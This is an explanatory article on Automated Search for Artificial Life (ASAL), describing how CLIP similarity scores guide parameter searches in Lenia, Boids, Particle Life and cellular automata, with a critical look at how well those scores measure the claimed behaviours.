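# CLIP-scored search for artificial life forms in Lenia, Boids and Particle Life

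## Artificial-life simulations and how CLIP compares pictures

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of living systems through imitations of them, many of which are computer simulations. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986 and organised its first conference, in Los Alamos, the next year. Its researchers are interested in "life as it could be" as well as life as biologists know it, so many of their simulations don't copy any real organism. A typical simulation has many simple parts and a rule for how each part affects its neighbours. Depending on the rule, the parts may die out, fill the screen, or form shapes that crawl, spin or split in two.

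Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL) is a method for finding interesting simulation rules without a person watching every run. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025) score the runs with a foundation model, a large neural network that one group trains on broad data and others reuse for many tasks. The model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, which a computer can compare to measure how closely a picture matches a text or another picture.

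Akarsh Kumar, Chris Lu, Louis Kirsch, Yujin Tang, Kenneth Stanley, Phillip Isola and David Ha posted the ASAL paper as a preprint in December 2024, and the journal *Artificial Life* published it in 2025. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that announced the work, names MIT, OpenAI, the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA and Stanley as its collaborators. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* is also the title of Kumar's MIT graduate thesis, which Isola advised.

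### Why researchers search among rules

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, in which every cell is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The rule contains nothing about movement, yet small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and people have built working computers inside it. People discovered this behaviour by running the automaton, since it isn't apparent from the rule.

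The problem gets worse as rules gain parameters. Sakana AI compares the task to designing the periodic table from scratch, which would mean specifying by hand how every pair of elements interacts and hoping that something like chemistry comes out. The company says the most compelling simulations in the field took months or years to design.

One remedy before ASAL was to have a person choose among patterns generated by a program. In *Lenia*, Chan (2018) catalogued more than 400 "species" of pattern, in 18 families, within a single type of cellular automaton. He found many of them by interactive evolution, in which a program proposes variants and a person picks the ones worth pursuing. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (Chan, 2020) enlarged the rules so much that one moderately complex case had 105 parameters, and a single pattern in it took 24,000 values to write down. Searching by hand had become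 "difficult if not impossible", so Chan's programs generated candidates at random or by mutation and discarded any pattern that vanished or overran the grid. A person then chose among the remaining patterns for their novelty, looks or promise for further study.

ASAL automates that last choice. Survival is easy to check with a program, but visual appeal is much harder. ASAL uses a model trained on captioned pictures, in the hope that its scores are a usable substitute.

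### The five substrates

A substrate is a family of simulations that share a type of rule but differ in their parameters. All Lenia simulations, for example, form one substrate. A rollout is one run of a simulation from its starting state for a fixed number of steps. Kumar and colleagues tried ASAL on five substrates, and the details of each matter because a search can only find what its substrate can produce.

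The smallest of the five is the family of life-like cellular automata, which includes the Game of Life. Each cell is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are live. A rule must specify the next state for nine possible neighbour counts for a dead cell and nine for a live one, so the family contains 2^18, or 262,144, rules. ASAL runs them on a 64×64 grid from random starting states. A computer can try every rule in this family, which is not feasible for the other four.

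Lenia comes from smoothing out everything in the Game of Life that moves in whole steps. A cell holds any value between 0 and 1, its neighbourhood is a disc of adjustable radius, and time advances in small increments. At each step the program does the following for every cell:

1. It takes a weighted average of the values in the disc around the cell. The weights form one or more rings, and together they make up the kernel, K.
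2. It feeds that average into a growth function, G, which returns a number between −1 and 1.
3. It adds a small fraction of the result, dt, to the cell's value, and clips the total so that it stays between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with A^t for the whole grid at time t, K ∗ A^t for the weighted averages and the square brackets for the clipping:

$$A^{t+dt} = \left[A^t + dt\; G(K * A^t)\right]_0^1$$

A common choice for the growth function is a bell-shaped hump with centre μ and width σ:

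$$G(u) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

Chan plots this function for μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.03, for which a cell grows only if the average of its surroundings is within about 0.035 of μ. A cell whose surroundings average 0.30 grows at the maximum rate of 1. At an average of 0.33 the rate is about 0.21, and at 0.36 it is about −0.73, so the cell shrinks. Cells therefore fade when their surroundings are too dense or too sparse. A pattern persists if its shape keeps recreating the right density in the right places, and there is no obvious way to tell from μ and σ which shapes will do that.

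ASAL searches the expanded version of Lenia from Chan's second paper. This version has several stacked grids, called channels, and several kernels, some of which read one channel and write to another. In ASAL's configuration, 45 numbers set the dynamics and another 3,072 set the starting state, a block of 32 by 32 cells in three channels, so the search picks the initial pattern as well as the rule. The number of parameters depends on the set-up. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025), for example, uses one channel and three kernels, which makes 41 parameters, and starts from random noise on a 64-by-64 grid.

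ASAL also centres its Lenia search on a solution that Chan had already found. This is a sensible place to start, but it means the search begins near a form that a person had already thought worth keeping, which matters when judging how much CLIP contributed to the resulting forms.

*Lenia* described no self-replicating patterns, but Chan later found that they are not rare once a rule has several kernels or channels. In the original version, only one of 18 families contained patterns that often survived collisions with each other, but such survival became common in the enlarged version. *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) reports that Lenia's gliders readily vanish, or explode into a pattern that fills all the space, when they interact. It also reports that they tend to disappear as the time steps shrink towards zero, so coarse time steps seem to help hold them together. ASAL uses the enlarged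 rules, so its patterns may be sturdier than this suggests, but a Lenia pattern that looks stable in one picture could still fall apart a few steps later.

Boids has no grid. In Craig Reynolds's original 1987 program, simulated birds flock because each follows a few hand-written rules: it keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their velocity and stays near them. ASAL replaces these rules with a single neural network that steers every agent. Its version has 128 agents, which move in a plane at a fixed speed. For each agent, the network takes in the positions and velocities of 16 nearby agents relative to that agent. It processes each neighbour separately and averages the results, so the order of the neighbours makes no difference. It then outputs one number, which sets how far the agent turns left or right.

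The parameters of this substrate are the network's weights. Nobody programmed flocking into them, so when ASAL's agents flock, it is because the search found weights that produce flocking. The substrate also illustrates how poorly parameters predict behaviour. Kumar and colleagues moved in a straight line from the weights of one Boids simulation to those of another, and the simulations along the way looked disordered and had the characteristics of neither.

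Particle Life, also known as Clusters, fills a plane with 5,000 particles of 6 types. A 6-by-6 table sets how each type responds to each other type, with positive entries for attraction and negative ones for repulsion. The table need not be symmetric, so green particles can move toward yellow ones while the yellow ones move away. Gravity and electric charge cannot produce this behaviour, and much of the simulation's liveliness depends on such asymmetric pairs. Six more numbers, one for each type, set the distance at which a particle starts to repel all others, which keeps the particles from piling up. The search therefore varies 42 numbers. The particles start at random positions and organise themselves from there.

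The last substrate is neural cellular automata, which keep the grid but replace the written rule with a neural network that every cell applies to its own surroundings. ASAL's design is close to one that Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues published in 2020, but it also learns the filters each cell applies to its neighbours, which were fixed in the earlier design. A run begins with a circle of random size at a random place.

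Neural cellular automata can produce a wider range of pictures than the other four substrates, but a wider range can also make a substrate less useful for research. As an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues describe a substrate whose parameters are all the pixels of a video. It would be the most expressive substrate possible, but useless for studying how complex behaviour emerges from simple parts. A good match to a prompt is more informative when it comes from 42 attractions and repulsions than from a network that can produce almost any picture.

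### From parameters to a picture

For all their differences, the five substrates fit one description. Write θ for the parameters of a simulation. One function, Init, sets up the starting state. Another, Step, carries the state forward by one step, and a third, Render, turns a state into a picture. The picture after T steps is then

$$\mathrm{RS}^T(\theta) = \mathrm{Render}_\theta\left(\mathrm{Step}_\theta^{\,T}(\mathrm{Init}_\theta)\right)$$

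where the superscript on Step means that the program applies the function T times in a row. A full rollout takes 256 steps in Lenia and in neural cellular automata, 1,000 in Boids and Particle Life, and 2,048 in life-like cellular automata. In Lenia the parameters θ include the starting state. In Particle Life and both of the other cellular automata Init draws the starting state at random, so one and the same θ can lead to different pictures on different runs.

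ASAL computes its scores only from these pictures, which its published code renders at 224 by 224 pixels, and not from the simulation's underlying state or rule. Recolouring the particles in Particle Life therefore changes the picture, and possibly the score, without changing the dynamics. Two quite different processes can also produce the same picture, in which case they must receive the same score.

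### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP from two neural networks (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a text. Both embeddings have the same length, which is 512 numbers in ASAL's code. You can think of each embedding as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Because pictures and texts share that space, a program can compare any two of them by the angle between their arrows.

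Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle. To compute it for two embeddings a and b, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

If embeddings had only two numbers, a Particle Life picture might have the embedding (3, 4) and the text "a caterpillar" the embedding (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers gives 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Drawn as arrows from the origin, both embeddings have length 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For a text at (−4, 3), the products would be −12 and 12, which add up to 0, so the similarity would be 0 and the two arrows would be at a right angle. A text at (−3, −4), exactly opposite the picture, would have a similarity of −1, the lowest possible value.

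The length of an embedding doesn't affect the cosine, so a picture at (6, 8) would get the same results as one at (3, 4). CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, which turns the picture into (0.6, 0.8) and the text into (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is then the sum of the products, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

### How CLIP's training ties pictures to words

The arithmetic is useful only because training lines up the arrows. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying texts from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they drew up 500,000 search queries, beginning with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and included up to 20,000 pairs for each query. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that OpenAI has not released the collection. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many micrographs of bacteria or screenshots of the Game of Life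 it contains. Those counts would be useful because the model has to score pictures that resemble both.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. A much simpler model, which predicted which words occur in a caption and ignored their order, learned to recognise the categories of a standard photo collection three times faster. The developers then replaced word prediction with the easier task of telling which caption goes with which picture. This task gave another fourfold gain in efficiency and became CLIP's training method.

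Each training batch contains 32,768 pictures and their captions, and the computer calculates the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Only 32,768 of these similarities belong to real pairs, while the other billion or so belong to mismatches. For each picture, the program converts its similarities with all the captions into probabilities and assigns a larger error when the true caption has a lower probability. It does the same for each caption across all the pictures, averages the two errors, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the result. Over many rounds, this raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of mismatches.

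CLIP's training error depends only on the differences between the similarities in a batch. Adding 0.1 to every similarity does not change the probabilities, so it does not change the error either. Training therefore never sets a level above which a picture counts as a match. This makes an ASAL score, such as a similarity of 0.3 between a rollout's last frame and a prompt, hard to interpret by itself. One has to know what similarities other pictures get for the same prompt, or what the same picture gets for other prompts.

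Two of ASAL's three searches rely on comparing one picture with another, which CLIP's training never does. Pictures end up close together in the embedding space only indirectly, because similar captions pull them to similar places. This should work well for subjects that people photograph and caption often. It is less clear what determines the position of a glowing smear in Lenia that no one has ever captioned, and only experiments with people can show whether the resulting distances agree with human judgement.

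CLIP also receives one still picture at a time. The standard example in ASAL's code takes eight frames from a Lenia rollout and computes an embedding for each. Comparing these embeddings can show that the picture changed between frames, but it is a poor guide to how the picture changed. A blob that crawls from left to right can leave the same two stills as a blob that dissolves on the left while a new one forms on the right. Some models take in whole videos, and the ASAL paper suggests them as a possible replacement for CLIP.

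### What ASAL searches for

ASAL uses embeddings in three kinds of search. The first looks for parameters with a high prompt score, which is the similarity between the embedding of a simulation's picture and that of the researcher's text prompt. The second looks for novelty over time, using an open-endedness score that measures how much each frame of a rollout differs, in embedding space, from the most similar earlier frame. The third, called illumination, looks for a varied set of simulations whose pictures lie far from one another in embedding space.

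Kumar and colleagues report success with all three, including previously unseen Lenia and Boids forms, and call the resulting measurements "human-aligned". Sakana AI is also enthusiastic, but concedes in its announcement that researchers cannot yet get truly fascinating worlds from a text description alone.

One of the prompts in that announcement is "a self-replicating pattern", which ASAL applied to Lenia. The search for a single target scores only the picture after the last step. Suppose that picture contains two similar blobs. One blob may have grown and divided, as Chan's replicators do. Both may have been there from the start, since in Lenia the search also chooses the starting state. Or they may have condensed separately out of a formless haze. If the pixels are the same, CLIP's embedding and the score are the same in every case. A high score could mean that the simulation has the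 property in the prompt, that it makes a picture people would take for that property, or only that CLIP places the picture near the words.

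## Searching for a match to a text prompt

For a single target, the prompt score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a simulation's last picture and the embedding of the prompt. Kumar and colleagues look for the parameters that make this number as large as possible:

$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\arg\max}\;\cos\left(\mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{img}}\left(\mathrm{RS}^T(\theta)\right),\ \mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{txt}}(\mathrm{prompt})\right)$$

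Here arg max means "the θ that gives the largest value", and θ* is that θ. A search involves making new pictures and comparing their embeddings with the prompt's embedding, which stays the same throughout.

### How the search runs

In Lenia, Boids and Particle Life, each round of the search goes as follows:

1. An optimiser, the program that steers the search, proposes 16 sets of parameters.
2. The computer runs one full rollout for each set.
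3. It renders the final state of each run as a picture.
4. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into an embedding.
5. The program computes the cosine similarity between each embedding and the prompt's embedding.
6. The optimiser uses the 16 scores to adjust its next proposals.

The optimiser works only with parameters and scores. If a picture matches "a caterpillar" except for a missing head, its score is slightly lower, with no indication of why. Kumar and colleagues use Sep-CMA-ES (separable covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an optimiser suited to these conditions that Raymond Ros and Nikolaus Hansen introduced in 2008.

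Sep-CMA-ES keeps a current best guess for the parameters and a width for each parameter, which sets how widely it samples around that guess. It draws 16 random sets of parameters, ranks them by score and moves the guess towards the best ones. It also widens the range for a parameter if the best sets were far from the previous guess in that parameter, and narrows it if they were all close.

The documentation for *cmaes 0.12.0*, a software library for this family of methods, includes an example with two parameters. The task is to minimize (x₁ − 3)² + (10(x₂ + 2))², whose lowest value is 0, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2. Moving x₁ by 0.1 from there adds 0.01, while moving x₂ by 0.1 adds 1. If the cloud of points were equally wide in both directions, most of them would have bad values of x₂, so the method learns to take smaller steps in x₂ than in x₁.

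The full version of CMA-ES also learns which parameters do well when they change together. To do this, it stores a number for each pair of parameters as well as a width for each parameter, which comes to about 4.9 million numbers for Lenia's 3,117 parameters. The separable version stores only the 3,117 widths. It needs much less memory and computation, but it can't learn, for example, that two attractions in Particle Life should rise together. The saving hardly matters for Particle Life, which has only 42 parameters, because the full version would store only 903 numbers.

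Sep-CMA-ES only ranks its candidates, so it doesn't need a threshold score for a match. The missing threshold becomes a problem only at the end, when someone has to decide whether the best picture is good enough.

Kumar and colleagues run 10,000 rounds with 16 candidates each, or 160,000 simulations per prompt. In Particle Life, at 1,000 steps per simulation, that is 160 million steps. A person who spent one second on each final picture would need more than 44 hours. Even so, the search covers very little of the parameter space. Trying every combination of just one high and one low value for each of Particle Life's 42 parameters would take about 4.4 trillion simulations.

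Each candidate gets only one run, from a single random seed. This matters little in Lenia, where the parameters include the starting state, but in Particle Life the particles begin in random positions. If every candidate uses the same seed, the search can favor rules that work only from that one arrangement. If the seed changes, a mediocre rule can win a round because of a lucky start. Rerunning the winning rule from a few dozen new seeds would take little compute and show how much its score depends on the starting positions, but Kumar and colleagues don't report doing this for their single-prompt searches.

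### What the searches found

Some of the prompts in Sakana AI's announcement are much easier to check than others. In Boids, "a Fibonacci spiral in nature" describes a shape, so anyone can judge from the picture whether the agents form a spiral. "Collective intelligence", another Boids prompt, describes nothing visible. Pictures captioned with that phrase presumably show network diagrams, crowds and flocks of birds, so a swarm that resembles them could score well even if the agents do nothing intelligent.

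For Particle Life, the company names "cell division" and "a diverse ecosystem of cells". The first is odd because the number of particles in Particle Life never changes. A cluster can break into two smaller clusters, but neither can grow to the original size and divide again unless it picks up particles from elsewhere. "Cell division" may therefore describe the picture fairly even if nothing in the simulation could sustain a population of cells.

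Kumar and colleagues write that the optimisation "works well from a qualitative perspective", meaning that the pictures look right to them. They also plot the score over the course of each search. These curves can show that the optimiser works, but a working optimiser will raise the score whether or not the pictures look better to a person. A stronger test would be to ask people who don't know the prompt to choose it from a list, or to compare each picture's score for its own prompt with its scores for other prompts. The paper includes neither test, so its evidence for success is the pictures themselves.

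Another weakness of the pictures is that the search scores only one moment. Boids agents never stop moving, so they could form a spiral at step 1,000 and lose it by step 1,050. Scoring a few frames on either side would show whether the form lasts. Optimising against a fixed model can also produce fooling images, which score well although people don't see the target in them, and lookalikes, which score well and look right to people but lack the intended property.

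### Why some prompts fail

Some searches failed. Kumar and colleagues don't list or count the failed prompts in their text. They think the cause is often a lack of "expressivity" in the substrate, meaning that no choice of parameters would produce the target, rather than a fault in the optimiser.

This explanation is plausible for Boids, where there are only 128 agents and the search can't change their speed. No steering rule is likely to arrange them into a detailed picture of an animal. An experiment on caterpillars in Particle Life, which Kumar and colleagues ran for another purpose, also supports the explanation. Neural cellular automata, the most expressive of the five substrates, succeeded with whole sequences of prompts. Their expressiveness may be the reason, but Kumar and colleagues also trained them with a different optimiser and for many more rounds, so the comparison doesn't separate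 the effects of expressiveness and training.

A search may also fail because of the optimiser. Sep-CMA-ES moves its cloud of sampled parameters towards recent high-scoring points, so it relies on nearby parameters having similar scores. Kumar and colleagues found disorder at parameters between those of two Boids simulations, which suggests that this assumption can be wrong. If good simulations occupy small regions surrounded by disorder, the cloud can easily miss them, and the result looks the same as when the substrate can't produce the target.

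A simple experiment could help show whether a search fails because of the substrate or the optimiser. It would use the embedding of a random simulation's final picture as the target, in place of a text embedding. The substrate can certainly produce this target, so if Sep-CMA-ES doesn't come close to it in 160,000 runs, the optimiser is at fault. Kumar and colleagues report no such test. Even a perfect result would leave the score itself as a third possible cause of failure. If CLIP gives a high score to a picture that people reject, the substrate has produced what the score rewards and the optimiser has found it.

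### The caterpillar in Particle Life

Kumar and colleagues also use the prompt score for measurement. In their main example, they searched for "a caterpillar" in Particle Life with different numbers of particles and found that caterpillars appear only with at least 1,000. They connect this to "More is different", a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple parts have properties that small ones lack.

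This is the best evidence for their explanation of the failures. The search varies the same 42 parameters whether there are 100 particles or 5,000, so the number of particles affects only what they can form.

Kumar and colleagues then tested which parameters matter most for the caterpillar. They swept each parameter through a range of values while holding the others fixed, and measured the standard deviation of the prompt score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sweeping one parameter gives scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. The standard deviation is about 0.006, so the parameter hardly matters. If another parameter gives 0.31, 0.22, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and the parameter ranks as about seven times as important. In the real experiment, the top-ranked parameter was the strength of an interaction between green and yellow particles, which the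 researchers call critical for the caterpillar's formation.

A sweep like this is a sensible first step in analyzing a simulation, but it misses parameters that matter only in combination. If either of two attractions is enough to hold the body together, removing one at a time will leave the score high, and both will look unimportant.

A bigger difficulty is that Kumar and colleagues never defined a caterpillar independently of the CLIP score, for example as a chain of clusters that crawls and stays together. They used the score for "a caterpillar" both to choose the parameters and to judge how many particles a caterpillar needs and which parameters matter to it. Strictly, they found that the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of the words "a caterpillar" depends on the number of particles and, above all, on one entry in a table.

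Comparing scores for a single prompt is the fairest use of CLIP's similarities, and it can still be informative. If the picture does look like a caterpillar to people, a change that ruins the score has probably ruined the shape as well. But CLIP may also give a lower score simply because a picture with fewer particles has fewer dots and more empty background. Drawing 500 particles as larger dots would test this. The threshold of 1,000 also depends on where one separates a good caterpillar from a poor one, which CLIP's training doesn't specify.

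The green and yellow particles raise a similar doubt, because many real caterpillars are green and yellow. The interaction between these two types may matter because it holds the body together, as Kumar and colleagues believe, or because it gathers caterpillar-coloured dots in one place. One could test this by colouring the two types red and blue and repeating the sweep. If their interaction still ranked first, its importance would come from the dynamics rather than the colours.

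Measuring the motion directly would avoid the circular reasoning. A researcher could track whether the same particles stay in the body, whether the body travels, and whether it recovers after losing a segment. If those measurements also changed sharply at about 1,000 particles, the comparison with Anderson would be much more convincing.

### Sequences of prompts

ASAL can also search for a simulation that matches several prompts in turn. The researcher gives each prompt a moment in the rollout, spaced evenly, and the program averages the similarities. For K prompts at times T₁ to T_K, the score is

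$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\left(\mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{img}}\left(\mathrm{RS}^{T_k}(\theta)\right),\ \mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{txt}}(\mathrm{prompt}_k)\right)$$

The researcher writes the whole list of prompts beforehand, whereas *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to write new ones.

Because the score is an average, a good match at one moment can make up for a poor one at another. Similarities of 0.32 and 0.22, for example, give the same result as two similarities of 0.27. The score also contains no term that requires the pictures to differ, so if two prompts are close in meaning, an unchanging picture can do fairly well on both.

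Kumar and colleagues tried sequences only in neural cellular automata, which they chose as their most expressive substrate, and replaced Sep-CMA-ES with gradient descent. In this substrate, a computer can work backwards from the similarity score through CLIP, the picture and the simulation steps to calculate how a tiny change in any of the network's weights would change the score. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues trained the original neural cellular automata the same way in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020), but towards a target image instead of a text prompt.

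Working backwards through a whole rollout of 256 steps would take a lot of memory, so the program trains in short stretches. It keeps a pool of 256 simulation states, draws 8 at a time, runs each for 16 steps, and adjusts the weights based on those steps. It does this a million times, for a total of 128 million simulation steps. A change that helps only 100 steps later therefore gets no direct credit, which may favour rules that alter the picture quickly over rules that set up an event many steps in advance.

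### "One cell", then "two cells"

In one sequence, Kumar and colleagues used the prompt "one cell" followed by "two cells", and they write that the resulting rule "inherently enables self-replication". Sakana AI describes it more modestly as a rule that allows a cell to split into two.

The claim rests on the argument that a constraining substrate leaves only a few ways to get from the first picture to the second. If a simple local rule must turn one cell into two, copying may be the easiest way to do it, and the search will find it without anyone having to describe copying. This is a good argument for a substrate with few parameters. But neural cellular automata are the least constraining of the five substrates. Kumar and colleagues left them out of their search for continuing novelty because they suspected that such an expressive substrate might not yield meaningful structure, and the same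 concern applies here.

Suppose the pictures really do show one cell and then two. Several other processes would produce them:

- The cell breaks in half, but neither half is able to divide again.
- The cell stays as it was and sends out a signal that sets off a second cell some distance away, built from scratch.
- The cell fades, and two new ones form in its place.
- A dark line appears across the middle of one cell, so that it looks like two.
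- The grid keeps a hidden count of the steps, and the rule draws one disc early in the count and two discs later.

The last possibility could arise in neural cellular automata. In the design of Mordvintsev and colleagues, every grid cell holds 16 numbers, and only the first three are its visible colour. Most of the others can carry information that never appears in the picture, including a clock. ASAL's automata follow a similar design. Kumar and colleagues also point out that when the numbers have no obvious meaning, as here, the search may have to find the rendering function too. This would give it another way to improve a picture without changing the underlying process.

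However, if the background is uniform and the rule has no random element, the first cell must have set off the second. Each grid cell responds only to its close surroundings, and a run begins with a single circle, so background far from the circle and the edges stays uniform until some influence reaches it. But the first cell could have set off the second without copying itself or passing on any instructions for making cells.

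Self-replication normally requires that the copy can also make copies. The two prompts don't require this, because the last image scored shows two cells and nothing after that affects training. An obvious test is to keep the simulation running and see whether two cells become four. Another is to cut out one of the two cells, including its hidden numbers, place it on an empty grid and see whether it divides. A rule that merely draws two discs on schedule would probably fail both tests. Kumar and colleagues don't report either test, though both can be done without CLIP.

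The rule also works from a second starting state, but how much this adds depends on how that state differs from the first. If the circle is just in another place, it adds very little. Every grid cell applies the same rule, so moving the start moves everything that follows, apart from effects at the edges. A circle of another size is a better test, but each run already begins with a circle of random size, so this case may also be much like those in training. The result does make it less likely that the two cells were a fluke of one start. It doesn't rule out a hidden clock, a signal or a dark line, all of which could work from any circle. A start with two circles that ended with four cells would be much better evidence, because there would be no reason to expect four from a rule trained only to show two cells at the end.

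### Steering a swarm with text

In *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) let a user guide the search. The user types a prompt, watches a swarm evolve, and can choose favourites or rewrite the prompt along the way. The swarm's agents follow rules much like those of the original Boids. The parameters include how far the agents can see, how fast they can go, how strongly they align, gather and keep apart, and how much noise affects them.

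The search loop is close to ASAL's. CMA-ES proposes 16 sets of parameters per generation, and CLIP compares pictures of each run with the prompt. The main addition is a small language model that translates the prompt into parameters before the search begins. Li and colleagues trained it on 100 prompts that they had paired with swarm settings, so that a phrase such as "gather like magnets" produces a reasonable first guess. The model also produces a second set of numbers, which keeps pulling the search toward the prompt. Their examples include "Three dividing cells" and "A snake that is eating", which describe events, although CLIP still receives only still images.

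In one task of a controlled evaluation with ten participants, Li and colleagues compared swarms generated from prompts with swarms made by adjusting the parameters by hand, for the targets "Jellyfish", "Galaxy" and "Eye". The prompted swarms had higher CLIP scores and higher user ratings, and more people preferred them. The higher CLIP scores were almost inevitable, because only the prompted swarms were optimised to raise that score.

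The ratings and preferences are more useful because they come from people, and Kumar and colleagues offer nothing comparable for their own prompts. But ten people is a small group, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the system produced the better results. They may come mostly from the language model's first guess, with the CLIP-guided search adding little. Comparing the full system with the first guess alone would test this.

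In another task, participants rewrote their prompts over three rounds, and both CLIP scores and satisfaction went up. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people can use language to control the swarm gradually. But when the prompt changes, the score can rise without any improvement in the swarm. Someone who asks for a jellyfish, gets a pale blue smear and then asks for "a pale blue smear" will see a higher score because the new prompt describes the image better. Scoring every round against the original prompt would separate improvements in the swarm from the effect of rewording.

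In the remaining task, participants rated prompting higher than manual adjustment on qualities such as creativity, control and ease of use. Those are the right qualities to measure in a design tool, which is what Li and colleagues set out to build. They later exhibited it as a game at Tsinghua University. None of the tasks tested whether a swarm that looked like a jellyfish also moved like one.

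## Searching for novelty that continues over time

ASAL's second kind of search looks for rules that keep producing new pictures for as long as the simulation runs, a property that artificial life researchers call open-endedness. It has no target picture, unlike a search for "a caterpillar", which is over once the picture looks like a caterpillar.

Kumar and colleagues describe open-endedness as a system's ability to keep generating interesting artifacts forever. The standard example is evolution on Earth, which has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) both point out that the field has not agreed on a more exact definition.

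"Interesting" is hard to define, so Kumar and colleagues replace it with novelty, which a computer can measure as distance in CLIP's embedding space. They concede that open-endedness is subjective, and use CLIP in place of a human observer. Pictures that score as novel may not look new to people, and the score has some odd properties even if CLIP is a perfect observer.

### How the score works

To compute the open-endedness score, the program takes a series of frames from one rollout and does the following:

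1. It computes a CLIP embedding for each frame.
2. For each frame after the first, it finds the cosine similarity with every earlier frame and keeps only the highest.
3. It averages these highest similarities.
4. It subtracts the average from 1.

In symbols, with T for the time of a frame and T′ for any earlier time:

$$\mathrm{score}(\theta) = 1 - \underset{T}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[\max_{T' < T}\cos\left(\mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{img}}\left(\mathrm{RS}^{T}(\theta)\right),\ \mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{img}}\left(\mathrm{RS}^{T'}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

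Kumar and colleagues leave out the last step and look for the lowest average similarity. Baid and colleagues include it, so a higher number means more novelty. The ranking of simulations is the same either way.

For example, an invented rollout has four frames. The second frame has a similarity of 0.90 to the first. The third has a similarity of 0.88 to the first and 0.95 to the second, so only the higher value, 0.95, counts. The fourth looks quite unlike the third but nearly matches the first, with a similarity of 0.99. The mean of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 is 0.947, so the score is 0.053.

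The fourth frame shows why the program compares each frame with the whole history. Suppose a simulation flickers between two pictures whose similarity is 0.70. If the program compared each frame only with the one before, every frame after the first would score 0.30, and the flicker would count as continual novelty. With the whole history, only the first appearance of the second picture counts as new. Over 32 frames, the highest similarity to an earlier frame is 0.70 once and 1 the other thirty times, so the score is about 0.01.

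Kumar and colleagues also tried a score based on variance, which measures how widely the embeddings spread around their average, but it gave worse results in preliminary experiments. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that the flicker would have a high variance forever, because its frames always lie far from their average.

### Static pictures, slow drift and disorder

A picture that never changes has a similarity of 1 to its own past, so its score is 0. When the picture does change, the score depends on where CLIP places each version. Kumar and colleagues don't report separate tests of these cases, but a geometric example with invented numbers gives some idea of what to expect.

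Suppose a blob changes slowly from blue to red over 32 frames, and its embedding moves along an arc in 31 equal steps. If the last frame has a similarity of 0.5 to the first, the arc spans 60 degrees and each step is just under 2 degrees. The cosine of that step is about 0.9994, so the score is about 0.0006. If the blob instead turned red all at once and then stayed the same, the score would be 0.5 divided by 31, or about 0.016. That is about 28 times as high, even though the first and last frames are the same in both runs.

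This may be desirable for a drift in colour, which few people would call open-ended, but a lineage that slowly evolved from a crawling blob into something with limbs would receive the same penalty. The penalty also depends on how many frames the program samples. With 16 frames from the same drift, each step would be 4 degrees and the score would be more than four times as high. Scores from experiments with different sampling are therefore not comparable.

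The score for disorder is harder to predict. In television static, nearly every pixel changes from frame to frame, yet every frame looks the same to a person. If CLIP gave every frame the same embedding, static would score 0. The embeddings probably vary a little at random instead, and in 512 dimensions they seldom return to the same place. If each frame had a similarity of 0.97 to the most similar earlier frame, static would score 0.03 indefinitely, about 50 times as much as the slow drift.

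Scoring a few thousand frames of pure noise would settle this. Kumar and colleagues don't report doing so, but their main experiment included many disordered simulations and gives a partial answer.

### All 262,144 life-like cellular automata

For this search, Kumar and colleagues ran every rule in the family of life-like cellular automata, so they needed no optimiser. They ran each rule from 256 random grids, with the share of live cells drawn at random between 5% and 40%. Each run lasted 2,048 steps, and the program sampled 32 frames from it for the score. That makes about 67 million runs and more than 2 billion frames.

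An exhaustive search has two advantages over the searches for prompts. It has no optimiser that can get stuck, so the top-ranked rule is the one with the highest measured score. Using 256 starting grids also makes it unlikely that a rule ranks highly because of one lucky start.

Kumar and colleagues write that the best rules show nontrivial moving patterns that neither settle down nor explode. They place these rules at the "edge of chaos", the boundary between rules that freeze and rules that produce disorder. This is some evidence that CLIP doesn't score disordered rules highest, although it rests on their own view of the runs.

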